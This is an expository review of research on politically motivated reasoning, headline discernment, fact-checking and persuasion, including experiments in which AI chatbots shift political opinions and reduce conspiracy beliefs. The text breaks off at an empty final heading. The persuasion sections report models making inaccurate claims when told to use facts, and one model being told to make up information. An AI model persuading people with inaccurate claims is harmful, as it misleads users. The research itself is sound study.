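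Researchers don't always agree on whether a replication succeeded. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration, reports reproducing the motivated numeracy effect but finding no greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues list this experiment among the failures, which seems fair, since greater polarisation among the numerate was what made the original finding so striking.

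These experiments provide evidence of a modest political bias but give little reason to think that skill with numbers makes it worse. Teaching people to handle numbers should therefore help them interpret political evidence too, although they may still be quicker to accept results they like.

### Bias or different starting points

People can judge unwelcome evidence more harshly without wanting to protect their side. Those who disagree about politics have usually read different things and come to hold different factual beliefs. When evidence contradicts what someone has good reason to believe, it is sensible to suspect that the evidence is wrong. For example, someone who reads that a bridge in their street has collapsed, but can see from their window that it is still standing, should trust the report less.

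Another of Kahan's experiments shows how hard it is to distinguish political loyalty from reasoning based on prior beliefs. As Tappin and colleagues describe it, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test and then judged how well it measured open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others had read that sceptics do. People on the left and right each thought better of the test when they had read that their own side's view on climate change went with higher scores, and the difference was largest among high scorers. Political loyalty could explain this, but so could prior beliefs. Someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming should expect open-minded people to accept it, and so has a reason to doubt the test if sceptics score higher.

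Bayes' theorem makes the point exact. Suppose one person is 80 per cent sure that a gun law reduces crime and another is only 20 per cent sure. Both then learn that an institute they had never heard of has reported that the law reduces crime. Both think there is an even chance that the institute is competent. A competent institute's reports are right 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one's are right half the time.

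If the law works, the chance of this report is 70 per cent, the average of 90 and 50. If the law doesn't work, it is 30 per cent, the average of 10 and 50. The doubter should therefore revise their belief in the law to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

The doubter should also become less confident that the institute is competent, because they think a competent institute would have had only a 26 per cent chance of producing this report (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), compared with 50 per cent for an incompetent one. The other column shows the believer's results, calculated the same way.

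| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Law reduces crime, before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Law reduces crime, after the report | 90% | 37% |
| Institute is competent, before the report | 50% | 50% |
| Institute is competent, after the report | 60% | 34% |

The doubter ends up with a much lower opinion of the institute, just as the students in 1979 had a lower opinion of the study that contradicted their views. Yet both people followed the rules of probability and moved towards the report's conclusion.

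The same evidence can even move people's views further apart if they trust different sources to begin with. Suppose two institutes publish opposite findings about the law, and each person thinks the institute on their own side is right 70 per cent of the time and the rival one 55 per cent. The believer's confidence should then rise from 80 to 88 per cent, and the doubter's should fall from 20 to 12. This is a failure of reasoning if they trust their institute because it praises their party, but not if they trust it because it has a good record.

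*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) quotes Kahan's answer to this objection. He argues that loyalty to a group may cause both a person's earlier belief and their low opinion of the evidence, in which case the earlier belief would only appear to have caused the low opinion. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because measuring people's earlier beliefs no longer separates the two explanations.

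Some results suggest that ordinary expectations, rather than politics, affect how people read evidence. In October 2020, just before the presidential election, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans tables like Kahan's about masks, lockdowns, a vaccine and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on all of them, whichever side the answer favoured. But in a politically neutral table about symptoms, 86 per cent of people concluded that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, although the researchers had given some of them numbers that showed the opposite. They had apparently answered from what they already knew about COVID-19.

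This is still a mistake, because the question was what the table showed, and background knowledge doesn't change that. Like many of Kuhn's interviewees, these participants failed to separate evidence from opinion, even though the question had nothing to do with politics.

Yu and Opfer tried to compare the two explanations directly. In their sample of 1,000 Americans, numeracy did not increase the effect of political identity. It did help people more when the table agreed with their prior beliefs about the topic, for both skin cream and gun control. However, they had not planned this analysis, and some of their data look odd. People with higher numeracy did worse on two of the four versions, and overall accuracy was close to chance.

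They also found that drawing each row of the table as a line, with the shares of good and bad outcomes in different colours, raised the proportion of correct answers from 43 to 56 per cent. The improvement was as large for the skin cream as for gun control, so part of what looks like political bias in such tasks is probably difficulty with fractions.

Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for earlier beliefs. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer agreed with what they already believed, and a separate 8 points more likely when it suited their politics. This is the best evidence here that politics has an effect of its own, though a short survey measures beliefs only roughly, so the 8 points may still include some influence from earlier beliefs.

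### Measuring how far people move

Tappin and colleagues instead calculated how much each person ought to change their mind. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, such as that only 10 cents of every dollar from the Clinton Foundation goes to charitable causes. Eight statements favoured each party, and half of each set were true. Participants said how likely each statement was to be true, from 0 to 100 per cent, and then saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later they judged all the statements again.

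Someone who had started at 60 per cent and seen "TRUE" should have moved to

$$\frac{0.6 \times \frac{2}{3}}{0.6 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

A biased person would change their belief too much after good news for their party and too little after bad news. The right amount of change is calculated from each person's own initial belief, so a Democrat and a Republican who start with different beliefs can both count as unbiased.

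In a further experiment, 1,004 people judged for themselves how reliable the signals were. Someone who was 70 per cent sure a statement was true should have moved to 90 per cent after seeing "TRUE" if they thought the signals were right 80 per cent of the time, but only to 74 per cent if they thought the signals were right 55 per cent of the time.

Tappin and colleagues found little political bias in either experiment. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test came somewhat closer to the correct figures. They also responded relatively more to good news for their party than low scorers did. In the first experiment, this difference reflected high scorers' greater accuracy, though it resembles the bias Kahan described. Low scorers had given too much weight to bad news and too little to good news. In the other experiment, most people changed their minds too little, whether the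 news was good or bad.

These results are good evidence that people can revise political beliefs fairly when the evidence is simple, but real political evidence seldom is. A one-word signal of known accuracy gives people no argument to dispute, and the statements were less contentious than claims about gun control or abortion. When people judged the signals' reliability for themselves, anyone who called them unreliable for political reasons would have been counted as unbiased.

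### A German measure of individual bias

The experiments so far compare groups, so they can't show whether a particular person is biased. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, using signal detection theory, which separates accuracy from bias. They gave Germans 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct answer suited the left for half of the claims and the right for the other half. For example, it suits the right that building an electric car takes more energy than building a car with a combustion engine.

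An unbiased person should do equally well on both halves. Stolp and colleagues measure bias as

$$b' = z(\text{share correct, right-leaning}) - z(\text{share correct, left-leaning})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who gets 80 per cent of the right-leaning answers and 50 per cent of the left-leaning ones scores about 0.84, a lean to the right. This differs from response bias, since a person can favour one side without calling more claims true overall.

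In the main sample of 1,359 people, education had almost no relation to how biased people were. Those who knew more about politics were slightly more biased, with a correlation of 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who leaned one way on climate tended to lean the same way on migration, though the correlation was a moderate 0.35. How strongly they leaned on one issue was only weakly related to how strongly they leaned on the other. People's political values predicted their answers better than their party did.

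The test can't show how common bias is, because Stolp and colleagues started with 30 claims and kept mostly those on which people's political leaning predicted their answers. A set chosen that way is bound to divide left from right. Participants also had no evidence to weigh, so they had to rely on what they had picked up elsewhere. Someone who reads a left-wing newspaper every day will know more facts that suit the left, even if they reason well. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show which mental process produced the answers.

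The finding about education is more informative. Schooling doesn't seem to make people much more even-handed or any more partisan, which fits what Stanovich and West found for many other biases.

### When people are told they are wrong

Someone who resists evidence strongly enough might believe a false claim more firmly after seeing it corrected. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They had students read a news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions of the article also described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, the correction raised the share who believed Iraq had the weapons from about a third to nearly two-thirds.

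The idea spread widely, and some journalists and officials began to worry that fact-checking did more harm than good. But the original evidence was thin, since the experiment had 130 participants and only some were conservatives. In a second experiment, Nyhan and Reifler did not find the same general effect for Iraq, although they did find one among conservatives for the claim that tax cuts had increased government revenue.

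In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, testing corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants. They found no correction that reliably backfired. People on both sides usually moved towards the facts, even when the correction embarrassed a politician they supported. Backfire may still happen with particular people or topics, but it is not the normal response.

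Researchers who have pooled many experiments disagree about how much corrections help. Nathan Walter and colleagues combined 30 studies of political fact-checking in 2020 and found that it improved the accuracy of beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who had read a fact-check would hold more accurate beliefs than about 61 per cent of people who had not. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 74 reports on false claims about science in 2023 and estimated a smaller effect of 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. They also found that corrections were less effective on politically divisive subjects. False claims can also keep influencing people who have accepted the correction.

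Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Asking people to repeat a fact they have just read gives a larger effect than asking about a broader belief that depends on it, and neither measures whether their political preferences have changed. Nyhan and Reifler later tested this with Porter and Wood during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed people a false claim by Donald Trump that crime was rising, and gave some of them the official statistics. The statistics made Trump's supporters' beliefs about crime more accurate, but didn't change how much they liked him.

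## Experiments on telling true news from false

Most news comes without a fact-check, so people have to decide for themselves what to believe. Psychologists have tested how well they do this by showing them real headlines, some true and some false. Participants do clearly better than chance, but in American experiments they get about a third of the headlines wrong. They also seem to do worse with new stories than with the well-known falsehoods that researchers usually take from fact-checking websites.

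### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, people see about 20 headlines online, often laid out like Facebook posts with a picture and an opening sentence. They rate the accuracy of each one, for example from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Researchers mostly take the true headlines from mainstream news outlets and the false ones from stories debunked by fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact.

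Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 papers of this kind with 194,438 participants, 88 per cent of them in the United States or Europe. On average, people rated true headlines 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false ones. True headlines were rated more accurate in 298 of the 303 estimates and, on average, in all 40 countries. People were also slightly more inclined to doubt true headlines than to believe false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations.

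Both results are easier to picture on a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 1 (completely accurate). The average rating was 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones, while a perfect judge would have given 1 and 0. So

$$\text{discernment} = 0.60 - 0.36 = 0.24$$

$$\text{response bias} = \underbrace{(1 - 0.60)}_{\text{error on true}} - \underbrace{0.36}_{\text{error on false}} = 0.04$$

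Someone with no idea which headlines were true could rate them all 0.5 and be off by 0.5 every time. The participants were off by 0.38 on average, which is only about a quarter less.

Some of the remaining error comes from cautious ratings. On a four-point scale, a person who calls every true headline "somewhat accurate" and every false one "not very accurate" has sorted them all correctly, yet their average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, are only 0.67 and 0.33. Such averages therefore don't show how often people are wrong. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) counted right and wrong answers in the original data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements. Participants correctly judged 68.5 per cent of the true headlines and 67.2 per cent of the false ones.

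These figures show no lean towards scepticism. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the lean was strongest in experiments with four-point scales and almost disappeared in those with seven-point scales. The evidence that people can tell true headlines from false is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are too sceptical.

### How many people can do it

About 80 per cent of the individuals in Pfänder and Altay's data had discernment above zero, but that is a low standard. Someone who accepts six of ten true headlines and five of ten false ones meets it despite misjudging nine of the 20.

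The 80 per cent figure also suggests that people differ a lot. If everyone had a 68 per cent chance of judging each headline correctly, about 93 per cent would score above zero on a 20-headline test. But if a third of people were guessing and the rest had a 77 per cent chance of being right, the average would still be 68 per cent, and almost exactly 80 per cent would score above zero. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different collections of experiments and a gradual spread of ability could fit just as well.

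Some participants may well have been guessing, because many people who take online surveys pay little attention. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, report that 33 per cent of participants in eight of their studies failed most of the attention checks. Some of the people with low discernment may have been clicking through to get paid, in which case their scores are weak evidence of their competence.

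### Fresh headlines

The task may be too easy because experiments usually use false headlines that fact-checkers have already debunked, and participants may have heard that these headlines are false. Pfänder and Altay concede that fact-checkers' past work may explain some of people's apparent skill.

Three research teams avoided this by using stories selected by software or spreading widely at the time. Their studies had 10,170 participants, all in the United States. Pfänder and Altay report that discernment was lower in these studies than in the rest, and that people leaned towards credulity instead of scepticism.

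In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles, using software that looked for stories that were popular, likely to be misleading, or about health and civic topics. Individuals often misjudged the articles, but averaging many people's ratings gave good results. The averages were substantially better for a set of headlines that researchers had chosen for an earlier study, which suggests that the headlines researchers usually choose are easier to judge.

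Harder headlines can also lack a clear answer. Allen and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to research every article, and all three agreed on the category (such as true, misleading or false) for only 49 per cent of the articles. Some of the public's "errors" on such articles are disagreements that experts also have.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge articles within 48 hours of publication, before most fact-checks appear. People judged false articles to be true about 30 per cent of the time, and the figure was nearly 6 percentage points higher among those encouraged to search online first. In a second experiment, 1,010 people judged a false article, searched online, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer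 to true, while 5.8 per cent of those who had believed it changed their answer to false.

The searches often led to other unreliable pages. One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned no unreliable news sites, but 63 per cent of searches for "engineered famine" returned at least one. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned unreliable sites 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for other searches.

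Checking may still be useful. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by about 7 points in the first experiment, so it made people more trusting in general but had little effect on how well they told true from false. The professional fact-checkers whom Wineburg and McGrew observed also left the page, but to find out who ran the site. People who search for a false story in its own words tend to find others repeating it.

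### Politics

Political sympathies affect how much people believe but not how well they tell true from false. In 31 samples, Pfänder and Altay compared headlines that suited participants' politics with headlines that suited the other side. Discernment differed by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but people were 0.78 standard deviations more sceptical of the other side's headlines. A Republican, for example, tends to be more sceptical of stories that flatter Democrats by a similar amount whether they are true or false, and so judges more of the false ones correctly and more of the true ones incorrectly.

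Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they dislike, but not gullible about news they like. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Ratings of headlines people liked leaned towards credulity by 0.20 standard deviations, and the margin of error only just included zero. People were also more credulous with fresh stories, so they might well be gullible about ones they like. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes an experiment in which people in Ireland falsely remembered invented scandals more often when the scandals reflected badly on the side they opposed.

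### Who does better

Sultan and colleagues also compared different kinds of people and headlines. The table gives separate results for how well people told true headlines from false ones and how readily they called headlines true.

| Comparison | Telling true from false | General lean |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score on the Cognitive Reflection Test | Better | Towards "false" |
| Older | Better | Towards "false" |
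| More education | No clear difference | Slightly towards "true" |
| Republican, compared with Democrat | Worse | Slightly towards "true" |
| Headline suits the person's politics | No clear difference | Towards "true" |
| Headline seems familiar | No clear difference | Strongly towards "true" |

The result for education is surprising, because people with degrees do far better on the OECD's reading tests. A headline may give them too little to reason about, and knowing what has been in the news and which outlets are reliable could matter more. That would also fit older people's better scores, although older people who join online studies may be unusually comfortable with the internet. Evidence on whether people use the outlet's name is mixed. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged headlines better when they could see the name, while Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference.

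People with high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test had the largest advantage. This may not come from a habit of stopping to think, because the test also measures arithmetic, and Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what it captures. High scorers were also slightly more swayed by whether a headline suited their politics. This resembles the pattern Kahan found with numeracy, which later experiments mostly failed to replicate. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small.

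Part of the gap between Republicans and Democrats may come from the mix of stories in circulation. In one of the three studies with fresh stories, Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond asked 1,204 Americans about political news in the first half of 2019. Every two weeks they picked ten true and ten false stories that were spreading widely on social media. According to Ohio State University's *conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), both sides made mistakes that favoured their own side, but more of the falsehoods supported conservative positions, so two equally biased groups would get different scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because Allen and colleagues found that Republicans also agreed less with fact-checkers about non-political articles. The size of that difference is uncertain because Allen's sample did not represent the country.

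Familiarity had the strongest effect, but only six of the experiments measured it, and they relied on people saying whether they had seen a headline before. People may be more likely to think they remember a headline if they find it believable. The effect is probably real, though, because experiments in which researchers repeat statements to people have also found that repetition increases belief. Familiarity may also explain some of the political lean, because people tend to see more news that suits their side.

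All of this evidence comes from the United States. The review *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* found no type of person who was consistently more susceptible.

### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

Pennycook and Rand think people share false stories partly because nobody asks them to judge accuracy on social media. On their inattention account, most people don't want to spread falsehoods and could recognise many of them, but they don't think about accuracy when they decide what to share.

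*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* contrasts this explanation with another, that people know the stories are false and share them anyway, perhaps to cause trouble. If so, reminding them about accuracy should not change what they share. In the usual test, some participants first rate the accuracy of one headline unrelated to politics or COVID-19. Everyone then says how likely they would be to share other headlines. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 of their own experiments with this and similar prompts, involving 26,863 people. The table gives the average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

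| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Without a prompt, people were almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones. The prompts increased the difference by about 70 per cent, but that figure is large mainly because the initial difference was so small. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about a tenth. As the inattention account predicts, the prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least believable.

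But the difference after a prompt was less than half the 0.24 that Pfänder and Altay found when people rated accuracy. The comparison is rough, since the headlines and participants differed, but it suggests that inattention is only part of the explanation. A brief prompt may not hold people's attention for long, and it had no clear effect on those who failed most of the attention checks. People also share stories because they are funny or help their side, and may not share true ones they find dull.

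Some people share falsehoods because they believe them. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, found that people were more willing to share a debunked claim when they did not recognise it as false. Reminding people to think about accuracy won't help those who have already done so and reached the wrong answer.

The effect of the prompts may also be smaller than early results suggested. Pennycook and colleagues reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) that a single prompt nearly tripled the difference between sharing true and false headlines. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment with 701 people in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021) and found no effect. They found a small effect after adding another 882 people. Pennycook and Rand's pooled estimate is more trustworthy than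 the 2020 result because it includes all their relevant experiments from 2017 to 2020, published or not.

### Warnings that also reduce belief in true news

Accuracy prompts did not make people less willing to share true headlines, but other measures against false news can also make people doubt true news. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage about misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information.

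How much this matters depends on how common false news is. Most experiments show people equal numbers of true and false headlines, but Pfänder and Altay note that true news is much more common in real life. Suppose that 5 of every 100 stories a person sees are false, and that a warning raises the chance of rejecting a story by the same amount whether it is true or false. For every extra false story the person rejects, they will also reject 19 extra true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if the false story was about a dangerous cure and the true ones were about celebrities.

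General advice to distrust sensational writing could have the same drawback. False news tends to be more sensational, so style is a useful clue. But in *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) showed 203 adults mock social media posts and found that a clickbait style reduced belief in true posts more than in false ones.

Advice can also encourage people to trust good sources. Pfänder and Altay cite a 2024 study by Altay, De Angelis and Hoes, in which tips that promoted reliable news improved discernment and raised trust in traditional media.

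## Experiments in which someone tries to persuade

Unlike a headline, which seldom argues for its claim, someone trying to persuade can pick the most favourable evidence, leave out the rest and answer objections. In the largest survey experiments, AI systems that argue this way in text conversations of about 10 to 15 minutes move political opinions by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They persuade people most when they make many factual claims.

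A careful person should change their mind after hearing a lot of good evidence, so large effects like these don't prove that people are easily led. To tell careful people from those who believe everything, researchers have to compare responses to true and false claims, or to strong and weak arguments, because only careful people will respond to them differently.

### Single messages

The political scientist Alexander Coppock, who repeated the death-penalty experiment with Andrew Guess, ran 20 survey experiments for his doctoral dissertation. He found that people's opinions shifted slightly towards the information they read, whatever their background, ideology or starting opinion (Coppock, 2016). Most of the changes lasted at least ten days. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from a series of randomised trials and finds that messages rarely if ever backfire.

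The book's title refers to people on opposite sides moving in the same direction by about the same amount. For example, after reading a study that found job losses from a higher minimum wage, a supporter's approval might fall from 80 to 77 and an opponent's from 30 to 27. They would still disagree as much as before, but both would have responded to the evidence. This is hard to explain if people accept only what suits their side. But it doesn't show that they weigh evidence well, since people who were slightly swayed by everything they read would also move in parallel.

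Political advertisements have even smaller effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, so large effects on different groups were not cancelling each other out. The advertisements may have had little effect because people were vigilant, or because they already knew so much about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump that a half-minute advertisement added nothing.

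### What makes AI conversations persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A model then tried to change the participants' opinion in a text conversation, and the participants rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

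Talking to a model changed people's opinions more than reading a message from it. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message it wrote. The table shows how much more persuasive various changes made the models.

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best (open-source models) | 2.3 |
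| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is evidence against the fear that AI will persuade voters mainly by tailoring its messages to each one. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and some other techniques from psychology did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

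The instruction to use facts worked best, and conversations with more checkable claims generally had larger effects. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues rated only 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

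Even people who spotted every error could have been more persuaded when that version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, because they would still have heard about twice as many accurate claims. With that instruction, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which at least 15 or so were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, of which fewer than 8 were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test of whether people notice lies, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

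### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants gave their opinion on one of ten British policy questions and exchanged messages with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions and could win up to £1,000.

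In the table, each group's effect is the change in opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the questions a week early | 6.9 | 5.9 |
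| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the policy position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Some people near the middle of the scale would have changed sides without any persuasion if asked again, so AI's 16.5-point lead over the humans is more informative than the 48 per cent.

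AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical message of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. This is better evidence that claims persuade people than the link found in the earlier study, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. But the restriction also changed AI's speed and message length, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

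Participants showed little sign of noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. However, the researchers did not decide which conversations would contain falsehoods, so models that made more errors may have differed in other ways.

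Most of the effect had gone when the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later. Among the people who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. Participants may have drifted back to their old opinions because they had only gone along with a fluent partner, but they may also have forgotten good evidence or heard the other side since.

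### From opinions to actions

Researchers have also tested whether AI can persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave some participants £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

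In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

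The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

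With so few versions to compare, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also doesn't show whether people who become convinced are more likely to sign. But Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from people acting on a view they already held, which doesn't suggest that they reasoned badly.

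### Quantity and quality

There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to contain one that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

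Bayes' theorem shows why the size of the effect can't do so either. Suppose someone is undecided about whether a policy works. They hear $k$ independent claims, each of which they would be 1.05 times as likely to hear if the policy works as if it doesn't. Their confidence that it works should rise from 50 per cent to

$$P = \frac{1.05^k}{1.05^k + 1}$$

This is 64 per cent after 12 claims and 86 per cent after 37. So even very weak evidence should move a good reasoner by 36 points if there is enough of it. But a skilled persuader might be able to find 37 favourable claims whether or not the policy works. The listener could then learn nothing from the length of the list, and the right change would be zero. People moved 13 points, which could be too much or too little depending on how strong the claims were as evidence. Opinions about policy also depend on values, so the right change is even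 harder to define.

In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a new compulsory examination. Students who thought the examination would not affect them were more convinced by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the examination were more convinced by nine than by three only when the arguments were strong.

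Both groups could probably tell a good argument from a bad one, but only the students with something at stake made the effort. In the AI experiments, the researchers chose the subject of discussion and paid participants a fixed amount, so some participants may have had as little reason to evaluate the arguments as the students who would never take the examination.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

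Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence could change conspiracy beliefs. Influential theories held that such beliefs resist counterevidence because they satisfy psychological needs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the evidence was too general. They had believers describe a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered those particular reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

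The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker judged 99.2 per cent of a set of the AI's claims true and none false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that the public data contained rows that did not belong there. The researchers' corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall of about 20 per cent. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk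 conspiracy theories*).

Later trials examined why the conversations work. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect persisted in most of them, but it depended on relevant facts and evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, in an experiment with 955 people, that the arguments also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect did not depend on deference to a machine.

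In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced Republicans' false beliefs about the 2020 American election. The strongest believers changed most, although regression to the mean may explain part of that difference.

Conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts.

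Almost nothing was publicly known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more often urged caution. For instance, it pointed out that missing information doesn't prove a cover-up. Many of Kuhn's interviewees had failed to make this distinction between having a story and having evidence for it.

People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later. Costello and colleagues found no such effect of the conversations about Kirk on beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan, though participants in those conversations scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

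These trials show that many believers respond to evidence. But the AI argued for the truth, so people who believed whatever it told them would also have ended up with more accurate beliefs. Similarly, people who doubt everything do well on a test with only false headlines.

### Talking people into them

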